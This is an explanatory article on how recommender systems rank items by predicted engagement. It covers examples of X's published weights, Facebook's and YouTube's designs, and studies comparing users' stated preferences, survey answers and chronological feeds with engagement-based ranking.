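# Combining User-Chosen Objectives with Engagement Metrics in Recommender Systems

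## How a recommender ranks items and what it optimises

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a large pool. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook and X, the home page of YouTube and the front pages of many online shops. Nobody could look through the whole pool, so the order determines most of what people see. On most large platforms, the order depends mainly on predictions of engagement, meaning user actions such as clicking, liking, commenting on, sharing or spending time viewing an item.

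Platforms can easily record huge amounts of engagement data, but engagement is an imperfect guide to what people want from a feed. Someone may open an app hoping to learn something and spend twenty minutes reading an argument between strangers. A platform can respond by giving clicks and revenue less weight for everyone. It can also let each user choose an objective, such as learning or calm, and rank items partly by that. Either way, its engineers have to change specific parts of the existing system.

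### One request, from pool to screen

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on YouTube's ranking, divides a large video recommender into four stages. Candidate generation, or retrieval, cuts an enormous collection down to a short list. A model then predicts several behaviours for each candidate, such as whether the viewer will click and how long they will then watch. The ranking stage combines those predictions into a single ranking score and sorts by it. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to meet goals for the whole list, such as variety.

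X offers the most detailed public example. The company released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. It added the weights in August, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, follows one request from start to finish. Several sources together supply a few thousand candidate posts. One holds recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and another searches for promising posts using a learned profile of the viewer and their recent activity. For each candidate, a model makes about sixty predictions, including how likely the viewer is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend on it. The system combines these predictions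 into a score, keeps 50 posts and shows 35. The other 15 replace any posts that visibility rules remove after ranking.

After scoring posts, X makes several adjustments before showing them. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. X also holds back posts that are too similar to each other. It then applies a separate set of policy rules to allow each post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

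Facebook works similarly. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that a lightweight model first picks about 500 posts from friends, Pages and groups. Other models then make predictions about these posts, and the system scores and orders them. A final balancing step keeps several videos from appearing in a row. The first selection matters to anyone who wants to change what a feed shows, because weights applied later can't bring back a post that retrieval left out.

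### The ranking score

The simplest way to combine predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Each s is a predicted signal for this viewer and this item, and each w is a weight that sets how much the signal counts. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of the formulas in use at Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The model learns the predictions from past behaviour, but engineers choose the weights, often with the help of an automated search over possible values. Real formulas are more complicated than this sum. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes hundreds of further tweaks on a typical platform, which raise or lower items according to their format, their author or a prediction that they are spam.

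The example below shows what a weight does. It uses three of the weights that Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed for X in August. The predictions are invented. Post A is a provocative remark about local politics, and Post B is a guide to repairing a bicycle.

| Signal | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: weight × prediction | Post B: prediction | Post B: weight × prediction |
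|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.39 | | 0.31 |

Post A comes first, almost entirely because people are likely to reply to it. If the platform lowers the weight on replies from 5 to 2, with the same posts, viewer and predictions, Post A's score falls to 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.21. Post B's score falls only to 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.28, so Post B, the guide, moves to the top. The order flips at a reply weight of 3.4.

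As JOPR explains, such weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already done so. Hutchinson misreads them as points per action, as did people who worked out after the August release that one report, at −234, must cancel 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to have any effect. If the chance of a report is one in ten thousand, the report term lowers a post's score by about 0.023, which is less than half of what a 10% chance of a like adds to Post A. How much a signal matters therefore depends on both its weight and how large its predictions usually are.

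Platforms adjust their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out when discussing an earlier release of X's code. According to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X's weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and its penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from −43.2 to −55.72. Several commenters on Slashdot also objected that nobody outside X can confirm that X runs the code it published.

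### Six kinds of measurement

Platforms can measure more than clicks and replies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sorts the signals available to them into six categories. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven major content-ranking platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. LinkedIn and Pinterest staff are among its authors. The group spent eight hours debating 20 draft propositions, and the paper sets out the public evidence for each where there is any. Where there is none, readers have to rely on the word of people at unnamed platforms, who run these systems but whose claims are hard for an outsider to check.

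| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Daily active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that does not depend on who is viewing it | Clickbait, toxicity or informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A question put to a user about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
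| User-level survey | A question about a user's overall experience or attitudes | Satisfaction with the last session, well-being |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what the system will show that user in future | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

Cunningham and colleagues count a "like" as engagement rather than a control, partly because other people can see it and partly because a control acts directly on the feed. Surveys and controls both collect explicit opinions, but from different people. A platform typically sends a survey to a random sample of users, whereas a control is always available and collects data only from those who use it.

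The categories also differ in how they can enter a ranking score. A platform can predict a click or a survey answer for one person and one post, and give that prediction a weight. Facebook does this with answers to its "worth your time" survey, and Meta says its feed uses more than 100 prediction models in total. A quality score is just as easy to include. Retention and user-level surveys are harder to include because they describe a person over days or months rather than a single post. Cunningham points out that nobody can directly observe how much one post contributes to a user's retention. A platform has to infer this from experiments.

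### Four levels of objective

People often say that a platform "maximises clicks". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which such a statement could be true.

The highest-level goal is the company's topline objective, a total such as daily active users or revenue by which a team or the whole company judges itself. The next level is the long-term holdout goal. A team compares users who received its new features with a holdout group that did not, usually over six to twelve months, and takes credit for the difference. The launch objective, one level lower, is the result that decides whether a single change goes live, normally after a test of one or two weeks. The lowest level is the term in the ranking score, such as the predicted probability of a click.

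The claim about clicks might therefore mean that executives judge the year by total clicks, that a team gets credit for raising clicks over six months, or that engineers ship whatever raises clicks within two weeks. It might also mean only that a post ranks higher when users are more likely to click on it, which is compatible with almost any goal the engineers, team or executives have.

In the YouTube system that Wu and colleagues describe, the ranking score includes clicks, but the main reward is a measure of satisfaction with what people watch. The score is the product of two estimates: the chance that a viewer looking at the video will click on it rather than leave the page, and how much more future reward follows from clicking than from leaving. The launch tests used a measure of long-term satisfaction. The first version beat the old hand-designed formula on that measure by 0.21% and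 went live, and a better model of clicking and leaving then added 0.66%. "YouTube optimises for clicks" would therefore be a poor description of this design, though whether YouTube has measured satisfaction well is a separate matter.

Cunningham argues that leaders of social media companies care most about long-run retention, and that engagement is a means to it. Publicly traded platforms tend to report their number of active users each quarter, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. But individual teams often have targets for short-term engagement, mainly because it is easier to measure.

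There is decent evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases how much people use a platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Twitter holdout that had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016; those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram moved users to a roughly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These differences can't all be attributed to engagement prediction, because the ranked feeds also used quality scores and many other terms.

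It is much harder to say which weights would serve retention best. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations. Data from ordinary use are more plentiful, but they make it hard to separate the effect of the weights from differences between users and sessions. The workshop found no consensus on how to solve this. A company that sincerely wants people to return next year and be glad they did can therefore still use weights chosen because they raised activity last month.

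### Where revenue enters

Revenue has a clear place among company goals. In the score of an ordinary post it is much harder to find. The predictions that Meta uses most often in ranking posts from friends, Pages and groups concern things like clicking, sharing, watching and commenting, and none of them concerns what the post will earn. The predictions that JOPR lists for X are likewise about what the viewer will do. (A shop is different. There a purchase is engagement and revenue at once, so a predicted purchase brings money straight into the ranking.)

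Facebook's system inserts ads after scoring the posts and mixing in recommended ones. On X, inserting ads can change the order of the ranked posts, because the default program separates posts that are safe for advertisers' brands from those that are not, and may reorder ordinary posts so that each ad appears next to suitable ones.

Advertising also has a less visible influence, through the goals a recommender is built to meet. A user who returns every day can see more ads, so a company funded by advertising has a strong reason to care about retention. A launch test that counts posts viewed is also, in effect, counting places to put ads. But Cunningham also names advertisers among the parties whose complaints lead platforms to demote nudity, abuse and hate speech, even where this reduces retention somewhat.

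To give revenue less weight, a platform of this kind would usually have to change how many ads it inserts and where, or what it rewards in its goals and launch tests, rather than just lower one number in the ranking formula.

### What people do, what they say and what they can choose

A person's revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want, and their stated preference is what they say they want. Engagement is evidence of revealed preferences, while surveys and most controls are evidence of stated preferences.

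The choice between them is partly a dispute about who gets to judge. Cunningham reports that "hard-headed engineers" often take engagement to reveal what users prefer and consider any attempt to rate quality paternalistic. One reply is that a click records immediate appeal, before the person knows whether the item was any good. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed treated outrage as a sign of interest. Asking users avoids the charge of paternalism because they make the judgement themselves, but Cunningham notes that companies have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about material the company considers sensitive.

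A platform that does ask users what they want can let them choose a topic, an objective or a weight. A topic is what the items should be about. A person who picks cycling will get the repair guide from the example above, and probably some videos of spectacular crashes as well. An objective is the purpose the whole feed should serve, whatever the subject. Someone who picks learning should get the repair guide, a clear explanation of the local council's budget, and fewer crash videos. A weight is a number in the formula, such as the one on replies that moved from 5 to 2. Choosing a weight is the most exact option and the hardest to do well, because few people could predict how it would change their feed.

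Existing controls mostly work on topics and sources. On Facebook, "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it, and the Favorites list ranks posts from chosen people and Pages higher. The "Reduce" setting is closer to a weight because it lets users adjust how strongly Meta demotes low-quality or problematic posts. None of these controls lets users choose learning as the feed's purpose. To act on such a choice, a platform needs an objective score, which estimates how well each item serves the chosen objective, and must decide how much weight to give that score relative to predicted clicks and replies.

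## Checking where engagement departs from what users want

A platform should lower the weight on clicks more for content where clicks are a worse guide to what users want. Someone who clicks on a recipe probably wants recipes, but a user who clicks on a stranger's insult may later wish it had never appeared. Both clicks look alike in the platform's records, so the platform needs other evidence to tell them apart.

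### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has emptied a bowl of chips, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

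In their model, each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app. Only system 2's benefit counts as the user's benefit. The platform in the model aims to make its users happy and ignores advertising revenue, so anything that goes wrong comes from misreading their behaviour.

Four numbers describe a session:

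- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, it gets nothing from later items.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
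- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as the items appeal to system 1. That lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gains nothing and loses the time. Adding the two phases gives:

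session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

In this example, q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. The first phase lasts 10 items and is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. The table shows what happens when the platform makes the content more moreish, or instead makes it interesting for longer.

| Content | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
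|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Interesting for longer still | 0.5 | 0.944 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 8 |

A rise from 11 items to 14 can therefore leave the user much worse off or clearly better off, and session length alone isn't enough to tell which. The 19-item session with a net benefit of −4 is hypothetical, since a user who expected it would not open the app. The break-even point is p = 5/6, where sessions average 15 items. If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, sessions would lengthen to about 15 items and then the user would quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as going "cold turkey".

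Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose an item is worth 1.5 when p is zero, and its value rises by 0.04 for each 0.1 added to p. With q and W as before, the net benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, then falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and reaches zero just below 0.9. Sessions keep getting longer as p rises, so engagement is a good guide to net benefit only up to p = 0.5.

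Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. With p at zero, ten videos worth 1.5 each give a net benefit of 5, while twenty videos worth 1.2 each give 4. This matters for an objective such as learning, because a platform could easily mistake the longer series for the more useful one.

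The model also implies that a platform can safely maximise engagement if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A whole feed rarely meets both conditions, though one type of content within it might. In a feed that mixes sports highlights with science videos, p, q and v are weighted averages of the values for each type. The platform has to check each type separately, because overall session length doesn't show where engagement departs from what users want.

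All this is theory, and the model simplifies by assuming that items are independent of one another and that users can judge in advance whether a visit will be worth it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that behavioural data collected in bulk disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Measurement is needed to determine whether that holds on a real platform.

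### Engaging posts and good posts

Some of the evidence comes from comparing engagement with quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. When Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts in 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of them failed basic checks because they came from anonymous accounts or spam networks, were copied, or broke Facebook's rules. Participants in the industry workshop said the negative relationship between engagement and quality was often large, particularly for political and health content and for posts reshared through long chains.

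Cunningham compares this to selling apples on looks alone, which would leave people with beautiful apples that have little taste. Ranking by immediate appeal works well enough for jokes and pictures, which people can judge on the spot, but badly for factual claims. An honest publisher picks the most clickable true headline, while a dishonest one picks the most clickable headline whether or not it is true, so the most clickable headlines are false more often than average. Readers learn to be sceptical but keep clicking, because an intriguing headline is sometimes true.

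The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure from only the posts that users saw, because the ranking has already filtered them. For example, a pool of posts might be divided equally into four groups: engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, and dull and bad. Engagement and quality are unrelated in this pool. If the ranking uses both signals and drops only the posts that are dull and bad, every dull post that users see is good, but only half the engaging ones are. An analyst who looked only at those posts would wrongly conclude that engagement and quality conflict. Cunningham points out that the 2019 Facebook analysis may have this problem, because it is unclear whether it covered all available posts or only the ones people saw.

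Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is also not enough to establish where engagement departs from what users want. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources than ranked feeds did, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ranked feeds already included quality scores, so this result can't show what ranking by engagement alone would have done.

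Quality also differs from what people want, since someone may know that a post is trivial and still be glad to see it. Researchers therefore have to ask users whether they want to see a post.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author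 was expressing hostility towards the other political side.

The chronological tweets provide a baseline that accounts for whom users choose to follow. If the ranked feed were angry only because users followed angry accounts, the chronological feed would be just as angry. Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), based on how much answers about the chronological tweets varied.

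| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with chronological tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

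The last two rows are the most relevant to setting weights. People slightly preferred the tweets picked by the ranking overall, but they preferred the chronological ones when the tweets were political. An average over the whole feed would have hidden this preference about political tweets, and cutting the weight on engagement everywhere would have lost a small benefit on the rest of the feed.

The ranked tweets also made people feel more of all four emotions in the study, including happiness (+0.12 SD). The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), which used a different browser extension, also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

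Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship, less hostility towards political opponents, and more happiness.

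The drawback was that the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People felt no better about their opponents than they did after reading Twitter's selection. Using hostility to break ties between tweets that a user had rated equally worked better. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side, so a platform may be able to follow users' answers and still use a separate rule for hostility.

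The alternative feed was simulated from very few tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce in that pool. A real platform would have to predict most answers, whereas the researchers already had them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit covers a 2023 ranking system that has since changed.

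### Likes are not replies

Engagement also includes different kinds of actions, and some may be better guides to what users want than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They compared each user's own values with the values expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and protecting nature. A language model labelled the posts.

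The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with those people's own values, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was just above zero.

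The engagement data suggest a reason. The table gives the average correlation between people's own values and the values in posts they acted on.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. A ranking system that counts replies as a sign of interest will then show them more posts they disagree with, and they may reply to those too. X's heavy weight on replies, which put the provocative post above the bicycle guide in the earlier example, would strengthen this loop. If replies are the main problem, a platform could lower their weight without changing the weight on likes.

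The evidence for this loop is still limited. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up less than 7% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally. But the pattern is a good reason to check each type of action separately before changing its weight.

### Young adults and the news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants spent one minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts in a mock feed and reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the kinds they wanted in their ideal feed. The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference.

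The final sample was only 20 people. Kim and colleagues excluded four who showed no gap between coins and behaviour, because they wanted to learn how people understood the gap. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is, and the survey result partly reflects that choice. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many similar ones.

The interviews are more informative. Each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues then showed them posts from the same set ordered by total engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement order even less than random orders did. Participants also put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most found their own feed more satisfying than the engagement-based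 one.

These feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, which seems to contradict the drawback that Milli and colleagues found. The results may differ because the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while the young adults decided what would be good for somebody else, and it is easier to recommend opposing views to another person than to read them every day.

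Four participants ended up imitating an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they thought a company would want to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts by mistake.

### Which preference to trust

Economists have often trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues note that people's stated preferences may not predict their behaviour and may depend on the situation in which they are asked. People may also give aspirational answers. For example, someone who would like to be a person who watches lectures might ask for them but never open one.

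Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. They didn't label any posts "divisive" or "low quality", they made people spend a limited budget, and they used fictional users so that nobody had to defend their own habits. These precautions should help, although the study didn't measure by how much. They also concede that a person's "true" preferences may be impossible to establish.

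The wording of survey questions is a more practical difficulty. Participants in the industry workshop had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. On a five-point scale, most answers are 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also observe that a company can try out wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted to make.

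Clicks may mostly reflect what users want. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most survey questions correlate closely with engagement. When the answers disagree with another measure, it is often objective quality, since people rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". People do enjoy celebrity gossip and arguments. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. A critic could reasonably reply that someone who spent a pleasant evening watching silly videos did what they wanted, and that the guilt in their survey answer is the mistake.

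Defenders of surveys can partly answer this by pointing out that engagement data is biased too. A small fraction of users often produces most of it, while a random survey can reach even people who rarely click. Platforms can also combine both sources, and several already use predicted survey answers alongside predicted clicks.

Dissatisfied users could train the feed by ignoring what they don't want, which is another possible reply to the critics of engagement. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would take, again using two selves. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. Once they accept a recommendation, the singer's music keeps them listening for ten songs on average and calm music for four. A system that maximises listening will favour the singer unless the listener refuses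 that music more than 60% of the time. By refusing, the listener gives up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. In the model, only people who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, so continuing to click is weak evidence that a person is content with the feed. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering much easier.

Survey answers are the best available evidence of whether users want more of something. But people are poor judges of whether an unfamiliar claim is true, so a platform that cares about accuracy also needs quality scores. There is little reason to distrust clicks that agree with survey answers. If the two disagree, the platform should first check that the disagreement persists when the survey questions are reworded.

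### How to check a particular kind of content

Surveys produce far less data than engagement does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement reflects what users want, and relying on engagement data in those cases. A platform could do this as follows.

First, the platform divides its content into types, such as hobby guides, celebrity news and politics, and draws a random sample of the items it has shown. The sample must include items that people scrolled past, because a survey of only clicked items couldn't show how the two groups compare. The existing ranking has already filtered what people see, so the platform should also ask users about a smaller random sample of candidates that the ranking would have left out.

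Next, it asks the viewer one question about each item, such as whether they want more like it, and tries at least two wordings. At this stage, it should use the actual answers rather than predicted ones. One platform in the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, and several found that prediction accuracy varied between types of content.

The platform then compares the answers with the engagement it had predicted, separately for each content type and each action. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for predicted replies.

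| Content type | Want more: items with few predicted replies | Want more: items with many predicted replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby guides | 45% | 65% | +20 points |
| Celebrity news | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| Politics | 38% | 24% | −14 points |

For hobby guides, replies are a good sign of what people want and can keep their weight. For celebrity news, replies are almost unrelated to what people want. For politics, people reply more to posts they don't want, so the weight on replies should fall sharply or go to zero. The weight should depend more on the difference in replies between wanted and unwanted posts than on how many posts of that type people want. If people wanted few posts of a given type but replied most to the ones they did want, the platform should show less of that type while still using replies to choose among its posts.

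Detecting small gaps requires large samples. With around 770 independent answers in each cell, the margin of error on a gap is about 5 percentage points, so the 2-point difference for celebrity news could easily be due to chance. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who dismiss them, so the platform should compare the two groups' ordinary behaviour before relying on the result.

Questions about single items can miss the problem in the two-selves model, where each post seems fine but the session goes on too long. To detect this, the platform can ask people how satisfied they were with a whole session and plot the answers against its length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. The platform can also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the worked example, the difference between intended and actual use grows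 from one item to four as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this difference, because it is zero for a user who never visits, and content that people slightly overuse may still benefit them most.

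## Lowering the weight of clicks and revenue for everyone

If a platform finds that people reply most to the political posts they least want to see, it can lower the weight on those replies for everyone, without asking users to choose a setting. The most drastic such change is to stop ranking by predicted engagement. Several platforms have tried this by giving some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

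### Feeds without engagement ranking

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election campaign. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, run on X in 2023. The table shows these results alongside two older company tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

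| Platform | Length | Change in use | Change in what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | 38% fewer posts a day | "Marginally abusive" posts up 8% |
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time down 3% and still falling | – |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time down 20% | Untrustworthy sources up 70%, uncivil content down by almost half |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time down 10% | Untrustworthy sources up 20% |
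| X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Small fall, not statistically significant | Share of posts from news organisations more than doubled |

People on Facebook probably saw more bad posts in total, as well as a higher share of them, even though people who spend less time on a feed see fewer posts overall. If the number of posts they saw fell by 20%, in line with their time, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, they saw about 36% more posts from those sources (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36).

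Besides reducing uncivil content, the chronological feed had the advantage of showing Facebook users more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. None of this measurably changed polarisation or political knowledge within three months. The company also lost some of its users' time to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that participants spent about two more hours on TikTok and nearly six more on YouTube over the study period.

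Moving everyone to a chronological feed could have different effects from those seen in the tests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the test groups usually kept some quality filters, so a strictly chronological feed might contain more junk. The tests also changed only what participants saw, while people were still writing posts for an audience with ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues raise this as a limit of the Facebook results, because ranking may influence people partly through the kinds of post it encourages.

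Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and off separately. Switching it on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06 SD, which could have been chance. This loss looks much smaller than the one at Facebook, but the two are only loosely comparable because the X figures rely on users' own reports of how much they used the platform, and between 11% and 15% of participants didn't keep to their assigned feed.

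Switching the ranking on also made people's views on policy and current news more conservative, by 0.12 SD, and switching it off did not reverse the shift. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. After people had used the ranked feed, their chronological feeds contained 28% more posts from such accounts. People who had chosen a chronological feed before the study may also have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. Still, a platform that drops its ranking should not expect to undo the ranking's past effects, because a chronological feed draws on follow lists that the ranking helped to shape.

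The effect on use may also vary over time. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months. But on the whole, removing engagement ranking is a wasteful way to deal with misleading clicks, because it discards useful predictions along with harmful ones, and often many of the quality scores too.

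### Clicks, watch time and satisfaction at YouTube

In 2012, YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Suppose that 20% of people shown a video with a misleading title click on it and give up after 30 seconds on average, while 10% of people shown a careful tutorial click on it and watch for six minutes. The misleading video gets twice as many clicks, but its expected watch time is only 6 seconds per person shown it, compared with 36 seconds for the tutorial. YouTube reported that clicks fell at first but that retention rose in the long run.

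Watch time is also flawed, because a longer session can leave the viewer worse off, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. YouTube later began asking viewers what they thought of individual videos. By 2019 it was predicting their answers with a neural network and using the predictions in its ranking.

Participants in the industry workshop thought that actions involving more time, effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a longer comment, usually matter more for retention than quick ones. A platform could therefore move some of the weight on clicks to bookmarks and follows without necessarily losing users. Moving it to comments is riskier, because people also write long comments when they are angry.

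### Comments and shares at Facebook

Facebook's early ranking optimized for clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In 2018 the company adopted "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), an objective that put more weight on exchanges between people, such as comments.

Facebook measured only small benefits from the new ranking. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, the new ranking increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. Measures of whether the feed was relevant, or showed people who mattered to the user, barely changed. These results don't establish that the change was harmless or useless. Workshop participants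 agreed that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to detect, even with very large samples.

One problem with rewarding comments is that an insult counts as much as a thank-you. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments or shares, but still used those predictions for other content. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they ranked political and health content. In the earlier example with X's weights, setting the reply weight to zero for political posts alone would cut the provocative post's score from 0.39 to 0.09 and leave the bicycle guide's at 0.31.

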